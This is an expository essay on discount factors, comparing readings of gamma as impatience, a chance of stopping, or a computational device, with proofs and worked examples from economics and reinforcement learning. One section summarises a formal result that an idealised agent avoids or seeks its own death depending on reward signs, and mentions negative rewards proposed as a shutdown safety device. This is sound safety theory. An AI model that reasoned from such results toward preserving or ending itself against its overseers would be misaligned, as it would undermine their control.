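# Discount factors: preference for sooner, chance of stopping, or computing device

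## What a discount factor is and three ways to read it

A discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much less an agent cares about utility that comes later. Utility measures how good an outcome is by the agent's own standards. The discount factor is usually written γ (the Greek letter gamma), and each period of delay multiplies the weight of utility by γ. Utility now has a weight of 1, utility one period from now has a weight of γ, and utility two periods from now has a weight of γ × γ. Economists use discount factors in models of saving, and computer scientists use them in reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward.

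People disagree about what γ stands for. Suppose an agent cares equally about every period it lives to see, but has a 1−γ chance of stopping after each one. Its expected total equals the discounted total, so people may read γ as a belief about survival.

### The discounted sum

Suppose an agent will receive utility u₀ now, u₁ in the next period, u₂ in the one after, and so on. The discounted sum is

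u₀ + γu₁ + γ²u₂ + γ³u₃ + …

More generally, a discount function D(t) gives the weight of utility at each delay t, with D(0) = 1. *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, by the philosopher Callender, uses the example of Homer, who will give up a donut today only for two donuts tomorrow. For Homer, D(1) is 0.5. If each donut is worth one unit when he eats it, two donuts today are worth 2, one today and one tomorrow are worth 1.5, and two tomorrow are worth 1. D(1) alone doesn't determine how much Homer values a donut the day after tomorrow. If his discount function is exponential, meaning D(t) = γᵗ, then γ is 0.5, so a donut in two days is worth a quarter of a donut now, and a donut in three days is worth an eighth.

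Economists often quote a discount rate ρ (rho) instead of the factor γ, where γ = 1/(1+ρ). The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is a rough measure of how far ahead the agent looks. It equals the discounted sum 1 + γ + γ² + … for an agent that receives one unit of utility in every period forever. With γ = 0.9 the sum is 10, the same total as ten periods at full weight and nothing afterwards.

| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
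|---|---|---|
| Discount rate ρ | 11.1% per period | 1.01% per period |
| Weight after 10 periods | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Weight after 100 periods | 0.00003 | 0.37 |
| Delay at which the weight has halved | about 7 periods | about 69 periods |
| Effective horizon 1/(1−γ) | 10 periods | 100 periods |

In both columns, a little over a third of the total weight lies beyond the horizon, so the horizon is not a sharp cutoff. The difference between 0.9 and 0.99 is also large in practice. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 gives almost no weight to utility a hundred periods away, while an agent with a factor of 0.99 still gives it more than a third of the weight it gives to immediate utility.

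### Expected utility and Markov decision processes

Under the standard theory, an agent that is unsure what will happen should multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results to get the expected utility. The best-known defence of this rule is a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, restates using four conditions on preferences between gambles. An agent's preferences meet these conditions if and only if some utility function exists whose expected value ranks the gambles as the agent does. That function is unique except for its zero point and unit, which are also the only differences between the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. Probability and γ both multiply utility, so a 0.9 chance of getting something (with the alternative worth zero) changes the sum in the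 same way as a weight of 0.9 for having to wait for it.

Reinforcement learning puts the agent in a Markov decision process. At each step the agent picks an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state. The probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, has the example of a robot that collects empty cans. Its state is its battery charge, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring it one, or go back to recharge. It receives a reward of 1 for each can and −3 if its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its value from a given state is the expected discounted sum of rewards from there on. γ weights reward in the same way as the economist's utility, but the two differ slightly. Rawat (2026)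 points out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that a reward function comes from outside the agent as a known quantity, whereas economists have to work out a person's utility from the person's choices.

*Reinforcement Learning*, an early survey of the field by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996), compares goals an agent might have using a small problem in which the best action depends on γ. The agent chooses once among three actions, each leading to a loop that gives a constant reward at every step forever. The first loop gives 2 per step and starts after two steps, the second gives 10 and starts after five, and the third gives 11 and starts after six. With γ = 0.9, the loops are worth 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5, so the agent chooses the second. With γ = 0.2, it chooses the first. With γ = 0.99, the values are roughly 196, 951 and 1,036, so it chooses the third. The switch from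 the second loop to the third comes at γ = 10/11, or about 0.909.

### Money and utility

Most discounting in everyday life applies to money or goods, and the reasons for it can have nothing to do with caring less about the future. Someone who can lend at an interest rate r can turn £1 today into £(1+r) next year, so they will want the pound now even if they don't mind when they enjoy it. For this reason, Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, separated the discount rate for money from the rate for utility. He wrote that a person's rate for money has to match the interest rate, but that their rate for utility "may be quite different", because an extra pound does more for someone who is spending little than for someone who is spending a lot. People who expect to be richer later therefore have a reason to discount later pounds, but not later enjoyment.

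A good can also be worth more later than now, even when future pleasure gets no extra weight. In *Principles of Economics*, Marshall (1890) describes a person who stores eggs for the winter, expecting them to be scarcer then, so that each one will do more good, but not to taste better. Marshall warns against counting this change in usefulness twice, first in the estimate of the pleasure and again in the discount.

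*Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) distinguishes time discounting, which covers any reason for caring less about a later consequence, including uncertainty and changing tastes, from time preference, which is only the preference for having utility sooner instead of later. Philosophers often call the latter pure time preference to stress that it excludes risk, growth and changing tastes. Here γ multiplies utility itself, so it doesn't reflect interest or growth. It can still reflect uncertainty, because if the whole stream of utility might end, the probability that it continues also multiplies utility.

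### Where the formula came from

William Stanley Jevons had already separated these two multipliers in *The Theory of Political Economy* (1871), where he asks how a person should spread a stock of some good over several days. He uses three quantities for each day: v, the utility of the last portion used that day; p, the probability that the portion will be of use; and q, a fraction that represents the weaker influence of a feeling that is still in the future. People tend to divide the stock so that v × p × q is equal on every day. Jevons approved only of p. For "a being of perfect good sense and foresight", q would always be 1, so only uncertainty would reduce the weight of a later day.

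His illustration is a ship short of food on a voyage that will last ten to thirty days, depending on the wind. The crew should eat equal rations for the first ten days and smaller ones after that, because each later day is less likely to be part of the voyage. The crew is discounting for the chance of stopping, without any impatience. But the weights aren't exponential. They stay at 1 for ten days, then fall, reaching zero after the thirtieth, so no single γ could reproduce them.

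Marshall kept the same two factors and put numbers on them. Suppose someone would pay 10 shillings for a pleasure if it were certain and immediate. If the pleasure is instead a year off and has three chances in four of coming, and the person takes 20 per cent off for the year's wait, its present value is ¾ × 80/100 × 10, or 6 shillings. Marshall thought that all well-informed people would agree on the deduction for uncertainty, but that the deduction for waiting would vary with character and circumstance.

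Ramsey was harsher about the second deduction. In working out how much a nation ought to save, he gave later enjoyments full weight and called discounting them "ethically indefensible" and a product of weak imagination. Later in the same article he discounted them anyway, to see what would follow, at a constant rate of about three quarters of a per cent a year, which halves the weight of utility every century. He had himself discounted the distant future in an earlier after-dinner speech to a private Cambridge society. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023) reports a suggestion by the economist Ken-Ichi Akao that the speech gave Ramsey's personal rate and the article the rate proper to a whole society. If that is right, he could hold two values of γ without contradicting himself, because one applied to him and the other to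 society.

The formula in its modern form goes back to Paul Samuelson's 1937 article. *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* (Fievet, 2021) shows that Samuelson wanted to measure how much utility a person gets from each level of spending, and planned to infer it from how the person spreads a sum of money over time. To do this, he assumed "for simplicity" that people discount later dates at a constant rate. He called it "completely arbitrary" to suppose that people maximise a discounted sum of utility, and he disavowed any connection with welfare. Economists adopted the model anyway, which Frederick and colleagues attribute largely to its simplicity and its likeness to the compound interest formula, not to evidence that it was true. In 1955 Robert Strotz gave the constant rate a more principled defence by tying it to sticking to one's plans. But Samuelson had not explained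 what γ means, so later users were free to interpret it in their own ways.

### Three readings of γ

In their survey, Kaelbling, Littman and Moore say γ can be read as an interest rate, as the probability of living another step, or as a mathematical trick to keep an infinite sum finite. The interest rate reading makes sense when the agent can invest the reward. Utility can't be invested, since having a pleasant afternoon sooner doesn't earn the agent more pleasant afternoons. Without investment, the first reading becomes a preference for getting utility sooner, so the three readings that matter for utility differ slightly from those in the survey.

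On the stopping reading, γ is the probability the agent assigns to the stream of utility continuing to the next period. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, introduce the discounted problem as a process that continues after each step with probability γ, whatever the agent does. *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) uses the same idea to justify discounting evolutionary fitness. There, a factor of 0.95 corresponds to an average of 19 further periods of life after the present one. An engineer can also use this reading to choose γ. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) takes a process that a controller samples once an hour and that has a 70 per cent chance of lasting 20 years. This gives a γ of about 0.999998, far closer to 1 than the 0.9 or 0.99 of textbook examples.

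On the preference reading, the discount factor γ does not depend on the agent's beliefs. An agent could be certain of living through every period and still want its utility early. Jevons's q and Marshall's second deduction both represent this preference. No discovery about how long the agent will last can therefore show that γ is too low, although one can still object to it on ethical grounds, as Ramsey did.

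The computational reading treats γ as a device for making a problem solvable, rather than as a belief or a value. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), bounded rewards and a γ below 1 keep the total finite. The usual solution method, which repeatedly corrects guessed values, is also sure to converge, because each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore call mathematical convenience a dominant reason the discounted model has received so much attention. Pitis agrees that the motives have been practical, and adds that nobody had established that a fixed γ is suitable for general use. *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, a survey by Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, lists convenience alongside investment and a robot that can break down, and reminds readers to check whether discounting is appropriate at all.

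### Two questions about γ

The first question is whether an agent whose choices fit a discounted sum must believe that it has a chance of 1−γ of stopping after each period. Marshall's 6 shillings give some reason to doubt this. The weight in his example is 0.6, which he got from a probability of ¾ and a discount of 20 per cent. A perfectly patient person who thought the pleasure had a 60 per cent chance of coming would also pay 6 shillings, and so would a person who was sure of it but discounted it by 40 per cent for the delay.

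The other question is whether an agent that reflects on its γ should endorse the stopping reading or one of the others. An agent may have a γ it never chose, because a programmer typed it in or because a habit of impatience developed over the years. Endorsing a weight means still accepting it after asking what it rests on and what follows from it, which is more than acting on it or being consistent. The two questions can have different answers, since an agent might have good grounds for treating its γ as a chance of stopping even if the formula doesn't force it to.

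What an agent must accept to endorse its discount factor depends on how it reads the factor, as the problem of the three loops shows. With γ = 0.9, the agent chooses 10 per step forever, although waiting one more step would have brought it 11 per step. If γ reflects a chance of stopping, the choice is right provided that the chance really is about 10 per cent per step, and the agent must be ready to change γ when the evidence about that chance changes. If γ is a preference, the agent must be content to give up an extra unit in every later step, forever, to start one step earlier. If γ is only a computing device, the agent has no reason of its own to prefer the loop that gives 10, and it should regard the choice as a mistake caused by its method of calculation.

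## Why discounting gives the same total as a chance of stopping

Take a stream of three rewards, each worth 10, and a discount factor of 0.9. The discounted sum is 10 + 9 + 8.1 = 27.1. Now take an agent that gives all three rewards full weight, but thinks that after each one there is a 10 per cent chance of the stream ending. Its possible totals are:

| Rewards received | Chance | Total | Chance × total |
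|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.1 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Two | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 20 | 1.8 |
| Three | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 30 | 24.3 |

The last column also adds up to 27.1. Here, an impatient agent is sure that its stream of rewards will continue but discounts later ones, while a mortal agent doesn't discount but may stop after any period. The impatient agent's discounted sum equals the mortal agent's expected total for any stream of bounded rewards and any γ below 1.

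### The proof

Let N be the number of rewards the mortal agent receives. The agent always gets the first one, and after each reward the stream continues with probability γ. The chance that N exceeds 0 is therefore 1, the chance that N exceeds 1 is γ, and in general the chance that N exceeds t is γᵗ.

Reward rₜ counts in full if N exceeds t, and otherwise it doesn't count at all. Let Iₜ equal 1 if N exceeds t and 0 if it doesn't. The agent's total is then

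r₀I₀ + r₁I₁ + r₂I₂ + …

The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, even when the terms depend on each other, as they do here (an agent that misses the second reward also misses the third). The expected value of Iₜ is just the probability that N exceeds t, which is γᵗ. So the expected total is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

and this is the discounted sum. With an infinite stream, the terms must also shrink fast enough for the order of adding not to matter, which they do if the rewards are bounded and γ is below 1.

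The table sums over possible lifetimes, while the proof sums over rewards. The first reward of 10 is certain, the second has a 0.9 chance of arriving, and the third has a 0.81 chance. If every reward is 1, the sum is the effective horizon, so a mortal agent's horizon is its life expectancy in periods.

*Deterministic control of randomly-terminated processes* (2013), which looks for the best path through a network when the journey may end after any step, also assumes that the first step always happens. If the agent could stop before its first reward, every weight would be multiplied by γ once more. The stream of three 10s would be worth 24.39 instead of 27.1, but the ranking of streams would stay the same. Conversely, for any discount factor strictly between 0 and 1, one can construct a process that ends at random and has the same expected total.

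Economists usually trace this way of handling an uncertain lifespan to Yaari (1965), in *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer*. In Yaari's model, as Bommier (2007), in *Mortality, Time Preference and Life-Cycle Models*, presents it, expected lifetime utility is

∫ s(t) α(t) u(c(t)) dt

where c(t) is spending at age t, u is the utility it brings, s(t) is the chance of being alive at that age, and α(t) is the weight that impatience gives to it. Bommier derives the formula by averaging lifetime utility over every possible age of death and then integrating by parts, which is the continuous version of switching from lifetimes to rewards. *On Uncertain Lifetimes* has a version with separate periods and no α, so the chances of survival are the only source of discounting.

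Game theorists use the same result. *On the Monotonicity and Rate of Convergence of the Markovian Persuasion Value* (2025) studies a sender who decides at each stage how much to reveal to a receiver. If the game ends with probability x after each stage, the policy that is best for a discount factor of 1−x also maximises the sender's expected total. In reinforcement learning, *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) cites Proposition 5.3.1 of Martin Puterman's 1994 textbook on Markov decision processes for this result.

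### The same construction in a Markov decision process

In a Markov decision process, the rewards depend on what the agent does, so the two totals have to match for every policy. They do if we add an absorbing state, which the agent never leaves and which always gives zero reward. From every other state, the agent enters the absorbing state with probability 1−γ, whatever action it takes. We multiply every original transition probability by γ so that the probabilities still sum to 1.

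Suppose the can-collecting robot searches with a high battery, and the search leaves its charge high with probability 0.8 and low with probability 0.2. Multiplying these probabilities by γ = 0.9 gives 0.72 and 0.18. The remaining 0.1 is the chance that the robot breaks down for good.

Without any discounting, the value V(s) of following a policy from state s is now

V(s) = r(s) + Σ γ p(s′) V(s′) + (1−γ) × 0

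where r(s) is the expected reward at this step, p(s′) is the old probability of moving to state s′, and the final term is the worthless absorbing state. Take γ outside the sum and drop the zero, and the result is V(s) = r(s) + γ Σ p(s′) V(s′), the equation for the discounted value in the original process. With bounded rewards and γ below 1 the equation has only one solution, so each policy has the same value in both processes and the same policy comes out best.

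### Breaking the assumptions

The proof assumes a constant chance of stopping only to get the weights γᵗ. Suppose the mortal agent has a 10 per cent chance of stopping after the first reward and a 20 per cent chance after the second. The weights are then 1, 0.9 and 0.72, and the three 10s are worth 26.2. This is still a discounted sum, but no single γ gives those weights, as with the rations on Jevons's ship. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, treat discount functions as survival functions, which give the chance of lasting beyond each date. The function is exponential only if the hazard is constant.

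The chance of stopping must also be the same whatever the agent does. Dewanto and Gallagher's examples of stopping are a person switching off a robot, an engine failing because of the weather, and the death of a living thing. They warn that a single γ may be inaccurate if the ending depends on the agent's state or actions. Suppose an agent can choose a safe job that pays 10 per period with a 0.9 chance of continuing, or a risky job that pays 12 per period with a 0.8 chance. The safe job has an expected total of 10/0.1 = 100 and the risky job 12/0.2 = 60. A programmer who used γ = 0.9 for both would value the risky job at 12/0.1 = 120 and choose it. One remedy is to let the discount factor vary with the time, the state and the action. Ilhuicatzi-Roldán, Cruz-Suárez and Chávez-Rodríguez (2017) work out the equation for the best policy in this case in *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying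 Discount Factors and Random Horizon*.

Stopping can be correlated with rewards even when the agent has no influence on either. Suppose the second reward will be 20 in calm weather and 0 in a storm, each equally likely, and that a storm has a 20 per cent chance of ending the stream before the reward arrives. The overall chance of reaching the second reward is 0.9 and the average reward is 10, so discounting gives 9. But the agent's expected second reward is 10, because the stream ends early only when the reward would have been 0 anyway. Multiplying each weight by the average reward among the cases in which the agent survives gives the right answer.

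The proof also assumes that everything after stopping is worth zero. Suppose the mortal agent has an insurance policy that pays 20 if the stream ends after the first reward and 10 if it ends after the second, and that the agent cares about these payments as much as about its own rewards. Its total is then 30 whenever the stream ends, the same as without discounting. *Deterministic control of randomly-terminated processes* shows how to keep the discounted formula in such cases by adding to each step's reward the chance of ending there multiplied by the value, positive or negative, of ending there. The three rewards become 12, 11 and 10, and their discounted sum is 12 + 9.9 + 8.1 = 30. So a person who cares about their heirs has less reason to discount than the chance of death alone would suggest.

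The two totals also match only if the agent values a stream by adding up its rewards. An agent might instead judge a stream by its best moment. If the rewards are 10, 10 and 20, a mortal agent that does this has a 0.19 chance of a best moment worth 10 and a 0.81 chance of one worth 20, which averages 18.1. An impatient agent that shrinks each reward for delay and then picks the largest gets 16.2. People may not add up their rewards either. Bommier and Rochet write in *Risk aversion and planning horizons* (2006) that a number of empirical studies seem to reject the assumption that preferences over spending are a sum of separate terms for each date.

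### Risk about the total

An agent that follows expected utility theory averages the utilities of whole outcomes. The theory doesn't require the utility of a whole life to equal the sum of its rewards. The utility could be the square root of the sum, for example, so that raising the total from 10 to 20 adds more utility than raising it from 20 to 30.

Offer both agents a choice between the three 10s and a single payment of 27.1 at once. The impatient agent has a discounted total of 27.1 either way and faces no risk. It values each option at √27.1, or 5.21, and doesn't mind which it gets. The mortal agent also values the immediate payment at 5.21, but for the stream it gets

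0.1 × √10 + 0.09 × √20 + 0.81 × √30 ≈ 5.16.

The mortal agent prefers to take the 27.1 at once, and would even accept about 26.6. Both agents have the same expected total, but only the mortal agent's is uncertain.

Bommier (2006), in *Uncertain Lifetime and Intertemporal Choice*, points out that the usual economic treatment of uncertain survival assumes people are neutral towards risk about the length of their lives. Under this assumption, a patient person whose years are all equally good would have to be indifferent between 20 more years for certain and an even chance of 10 or 30, but most people probably aren't. *Evidence on individual preferences for longevity risk* (2015) reports a survey of Americans in which roughly 75 per cent of respondents were not neutral.

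Aversion to this risk makes a mortal agent discount more than it would for its chance of stopping alone. If the square-root agent can add a small amount to one of its three rewards, an addition to the first is certain to arrive, and it helps most if the agent stops early with a total of only 10. An addition to the third arrives only if the agent has already collected the other two, when a little more makes less difference. Relative to a weight of 1 for an addition to the first reward, additions to the second and third have weights of about 0.84 and 0.74, which are lower than the agent's chances of surviving to collect those rewards, 0.9 and 0.81. The agent is not impatient, but an observer who knew those chances might attribute the difference to impatience.

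Bommier's 2007 paper derives the same effect for spending over a lifetime. People who can't avoid the risk of dying young have a reason to spend early, because otherwise their lives might be both short and poor. The more averse they are to risk in the lifetime total, the faster they discount. In Yaari's model, where lifetime utility is a sum, the discount rate is the death rate plus the rate of impatience, and aversion to risk doesn't affect it.

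The difference can be large. Bommier imagines Americans aged 30 in 1937 who discount at 4 per cent a year, and calculates how much the fall in mortality up to 1960 would have lowered their rate. In the additive model, where nearly all of the 4 per cent is impatience, the rate drops by only 0.25 percentage points. If the 4 per cent comes from mortality and risk aversion, the rate drops by 1.74 or 1.93 points, depending on the form of risk aversion. These are simulations, so they show how much the models differ but not which is right.

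Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2024), in *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR*, found a similar gap in reinforcement learning. In their simplest example, an agent loses 0.2 at every step, with either a discount factor of 0.9 or a 0.9 chance of continuing. If the agent is neutral towards risk, both versions are worth −2. They then replace the average with the entropic risk measure, which for an uncertain total X is −(1/k) × ln E[exp(−kX)], where k sets how strongly the agent dislikes risk. The discounted total is certain, so its value stays at −2 for every k. With a chance of stopping, the total is uncertain, and its value falls as k rises, reaching about −3.7 at k = 0.4. Above roughly k = 0.53 the value is minus infinity, because the weight on a long run of losses grows faster than the chance of that run shrinks. Su and colleagues conclude that a discount factor is the wrong way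 to represent random endings for an agent that is averse to risk.

### Why the zero point matters

Adding the same constant c to every reward usually doesn't change how the agent ranks its options. The mortal agent's expected total rises by c times the average number of rewards it receives. If that number is the same whatever the agent does, every option gains equally. Bommier notes that, similarly, in Yaari's model, adding a constant to the utility of each moment doesn't change how a person ranks spending plans, as long as the chances of survival are fixed.

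If an agent's actions affect when it stops, adding a constant to every reward raises the value of longer lives more than shorter ones. Suppose an agent can choose a life that brings 12 per period and lasts 2 periods on average, or one that brings 2 per period and lasts 10. The short life is worth 24 and the long one 20. If every reward goes up by 1, the short life is worth 26 and the long one 30, so the agent now prefers the long one. Subtracting a large enough constant makes every reward negative, and the agent then does best by stopping at once.

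Adding a constant to every period's reward changes the total for a long life by more than the total for a short one. This is consistent with von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which leaves the zero point free only for the utility of whole outcomes, where a constant adds the same amount to every life. An agent that accepts the stopping reading therefore has to decide which periods are better than no period and give those a positive reward, while an impatient agent that never stops can put the zero anywhere.

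*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves a formal version of this result. The paper studies AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent that no computer could run, and AIμ, a related agent that already knows how its environment works. AIXI predicts what it will perceive next by considering every program that might be generating its environment. Some programs never produce a next output, so the probabilities of everything it could perceive may add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies. If the agent could perceive only two things next, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.3, it has a 0.1 chance of never perceiving anything again.

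They then construct a second environment in which the missing probability leads to an explicit death state that has a reward of 0 and lasts forever. Every policy has the same value in both environments. The agent therefore behaves as if death had a reward of 0, although nobody wrote that number down. Two theorems about AIμ follow, on the assumption that it always has at least one action whose value isn't zero:

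- If no reward is negative, AIμ never takes an action that is certain to kill it immediately. That action is worth 0, and some other action is worth more.
- If all rewards are negative, AIμ takes such an action whenever one is available, because everything else is worth less than 0.

Moving the rewards from a range of 0 to 1 down to a range of −1 to 0 turns death from the worst possible outcome into the best, because the implicit reward for death stays at 0. If a designer gave the death state an explicit reward and lowered it along with the others, the agent's behaviour would stay the same. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety device, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became capable of doing so. They add that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous.

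AIXI, which has to learn about its environment, comes to underestimate its risk of death. Suppose it starts out equally unsure between an environment with a 10 per cent chance of death per period and an otherwise identical one with no such risk. Each period it survives makes the safe environment more probable. After 10 periods its probability for the dangerous one is about 26 per cent, and after 50 it is about half of one per cent, even if the danger is real. Only its own death would be evidence for the dangerous environment, and it can't learn from that. However, the estimate falls only for risks it has run. If it can jump off a cliff and never does, it can go on believing that the jump would kill it. If an agent treats γ as a belief and its only evidence is its own survival, its γ will drift towards 1 whatever the true chance of stopping.

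### A preference multiplied by a chance

In Martin and colleagues' formula for value, there is a separate discount on later rewards as well as the missing probability. Yaari's formula also contains both α and s. An agent can be impatient and mortal at once. Let β be the part of its discount factor that reflects a preference for sooner, and s the probability it gives to the stream continuing for another period. Its expected discounted total is

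r₀ + (βs)r₁ + (βs)²r₂ + …

so γ = βs. As with Marshall's 6 shillings, different mixtures give the same result. An agent with β = 0.95 and s ≈ 0.947 ranks every fixed stream in the same way as a patient agent with a 0.9 chance of continuing.

*Diminishing Impatience* (Halevy, 2005) makes the same observation about people. Mortality risk and time preference enter utility symmetrically, and an outside observer sees only their combined effect. According to Halevy, the idea that uncertainty about lifespan matters to choices over time goes back to John Rae in 1834, several decades before Jevons separated his p from his q.

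The discounted formula therefore neither implies the stopping reading nor rules it out. An agent with β = 0.9 and s = 1 satisfies the formula with γ = 0.9, yet is certain that it will never stop. *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016), a thesis on planning with limited information, describes the discounted setting as "often mistakenly considered to have an infinite horizon", arguing that each step has a 1−γ chance of being the last. Calling the horizon infinite is a mistake if the process really does end at random. But if the process goes on forever and the agent prefers earlier rewards, the horizon is infinite and the random ending is only another way to write the sum.

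Facts from outside the formula can help separate the two factors. The death rate for Americans aged 40 is about 0.2 per cent a year, according to figures in Bommier (2007). If a 40-year-old has an annual γ of 0.9 and expects to die at the average rate, s is 0.998 and β must be about 0.902, so mortality leaves almost all of the discount unexplained. This seems to be typical. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, report that mortality alone predicts discount rates between ten and a hundred times smaller than the rates researchers observe in humans and animals.

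Even someone who knows the true value of s, and knows that the agent believes it, cannot be sure that the rest of the discount is impatience. Death is only one way for a stream to end, and Halevy also counts broken promises and rewards that disappear before anyone can collect them. A person who discounts next year's payment by 10 per cent may do so because they doubt it will arrive. Aversion to risk about the lifetime total can also account for some of the discount. Bommier proves that, for any fixed pattern of death rates that never reach zero, a model with no impatience can match the choices of an additive model with any non-negative rate of impatience, as closely as one likes.

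## How a belief about stopping differs from a preference for sooner

Two agents each receive a reward of 1 per period. Agent A thinks it has a 5 per cent chance of stopping after every period, and it doesn't care when its rewards come. Agent B is certain that it will never stop, but it prefers earlier rewards and multiplies the weight of a reward by 0.95 for each period of delay. Both have a γ of 0.95, so both value their future at 1/(1−0.95) = 20. If they add up their rewards and are risk-neutral, they also rank all fixed reward streams the same way.

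An observer can use four tests to tell whether an agent discounts future rewards because it believes it may stop or because it prefers rewards sooner. The tests are how the agent responds to evidence about its survival, what it would give up to survive, how much it cares about what happens after it stops, and whether its discount factor γ matches its actual chance of surviving each step.

### Evidence about survival

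Suppose A learns that its chance of stopping is 1 per cent. Its γ rises to 0.99 and the value of its future rises from 20 to 100. Before the news, A would have taken an extra reward of 1 now over an extra 1.5 in ten periods, because the later reward was worth only 0.95¹⁰ × 1.5 = 0.90. After the news, the later reward is worth 1.36, so A waits for it.

B never believed that it had a 5 per cent chance of stopping, so the news doesn't change the value it places on its future, which is still 20. If B learned that it too had a 1 per cent chance of stopping, its discount factor would fall to 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.9405, and it would value its future at only 16.8.

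John Rae, who wrote about saving in 1834, thought that people respond to danger much as A does. Frederick and colleagues quote his remark that "sailors and soldiers are prodigals". They also quote his claim that people who spent freely in the West Indies or New Orleans lived economically once they moved to healthier parts of Europe. But people who move also face different prices and spend time with different people, so the change in their spending may have had little to do with the risk of death.

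Sunde, Falk and Hermle (2026), in *Life Expectancy, Age, and Patience*, have much better data, on about 80,000 people in 76 countries. They measured patience with hypothetical choices between sooner and later payments and a question asking people to rate their own patience. They looked up how many more years a person of the same age, gender and country could expect to live. Life expectancy falls with age by different amounts in different countries, so they could compare, for example, the gap in patience between 20-year-olds and 50-year-olds in the United States with the same gap in South Africa. This separates the effect of expected years from the effect of age. Ten more expected years went with an increase in patience of 16.3 per cent of a standard deviation.

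One would expect this if people's discounting partly reflects a belief about survival, but it is only a correlation. Patient people may live longer because they are patient, and simulations by Sunde and colleagues suggest that this affects the result. Life tables also don't show how long people think they will live. Because the measure of patience is in standard deviations, it doesn't show how much of a person's γ comes from mortality. Sunde and colleagues also found more patience among people who had lived under better institutions, perhaps because they have more reason to trust that a promised payment will arrive.

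### Paying for survival

Suppose each agent can give up some reward to make its next continuation certain. For A, the future after this period is worth 0.95 × 20 = 19 at the usual risk and 20 without it, so A would give up to 1, a whole period's reward. To cut its risk permanently from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, A would give up as much as 80 per cent of its reward in every period, because the full reward would then be worth 100, and a fifth of that is 20, the same as now. B would give up nothing for either offer because it already expects to continue.

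B does care about surviving, though. If a new threat were certain to stop it after this period, B would give up as much as 19 to remove the threat, and A would give up the same to get back to its usual 5 per cent risk. So the test has to use the risk that γ is supposed to represent, because an offer of protection from a new danger wouldn't distinguish the agents.

The same offer can also measure how much each motive contributes when an agent has both. As before, γ = βs, where β reflects preference and s is the believed chance of continuing. Guaranteeing the next continuation raises the weight on the future from βs to β, so an agent whose future is worth V would pay up to (β−γ)V. If an agent with γ = 0.95 and V = 20 will pay at most 0.4, its β must be 0.97. It therefore believes its chance of stopping is about 2.1 per cent, and the rest of its discounting is impatience.

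This calculation assumes that the agent is risk-neutral and that stopping is worth zero. It would be hard to apply to people, who may pay for a safer car because they fear pain or have children to support.

### Benefits after the agent stops

A discounts later rewards only because it might not be there to receive them. Suppose each agent can plant a tree that will give someone else a benefit of 1 after 50 periods, whether or not the agent is still around, and that both agents care about this person's benefit as much as their own. A gives the benefit full weight and would give up as much as 1 of its own benefit now to plant the tree. B gives it a weight of 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.08, because it discounts anything that comes later.

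If the agents care only about their own rewards, neither will pay for the tree, and the test can't distinguish them. But many people care about others who will outlive them. According to Frederick and colleagues, Rae thought the two main motives for saving were self-restraint and the wish to leave something behind. An old man who spends his own money quickly but saves carefully for his grandchildren is behaving like A. If he gives little weight even to what his grandchildren will enjoy in 30 years, his own mortality can't be the reason. He may prefer benefits to come sooner, or he may doubt that the money will reach them.

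### Comparing γ with the facts

A belief about stopping can be false. If a program acts ten times a second with γ = 0.99, the stopping reading implies a chance of 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or about 0.24 per cent, that it lasts a minute, and an average run of ten seconds. If the program normally runs for hours, this belief is badly wrong. For an even chance of lasting an hour, γ would have to be about 0.99998.

Suppose the engineer now makes the program act twenty times a second but leaves γ at 0.99. The implied chance of lasting a minute falls to about six in a million, although the program is no more likely to stop than before. If γ represented either a risk of stopping per second or a preference for having rewards a second sooner, the engineer should have raised it to about 0.995. A γ that stays at 0.99 whatever the length of a step probably represents neither, and the engineer may have chosen it because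 it makes the computation work.

A γ that fits the facts need not be a belief. Tannira and Bettencourt explain that in evolutionary models, an organism's discount rate equals its death rate plus the growth rate of its population. Population growth matters because offspring born later make up a smaller share of a larger population. An animal could inherit an impatience that matches these rates without believing anything about death. If its predators disappeared, it might stay just as impatient, and its γ would then be a preference like B's, even though danger originally produced it.

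If people discounted only because they might die, their choices would reveal discount rates close to their death rates. *Even the Representative Agent Must Die* (Fenichel, Kotchen and Addicott, 2017) uses mortality and life expectancy to calculate discount rates for nearly every country, for governments to use in long-term policy.

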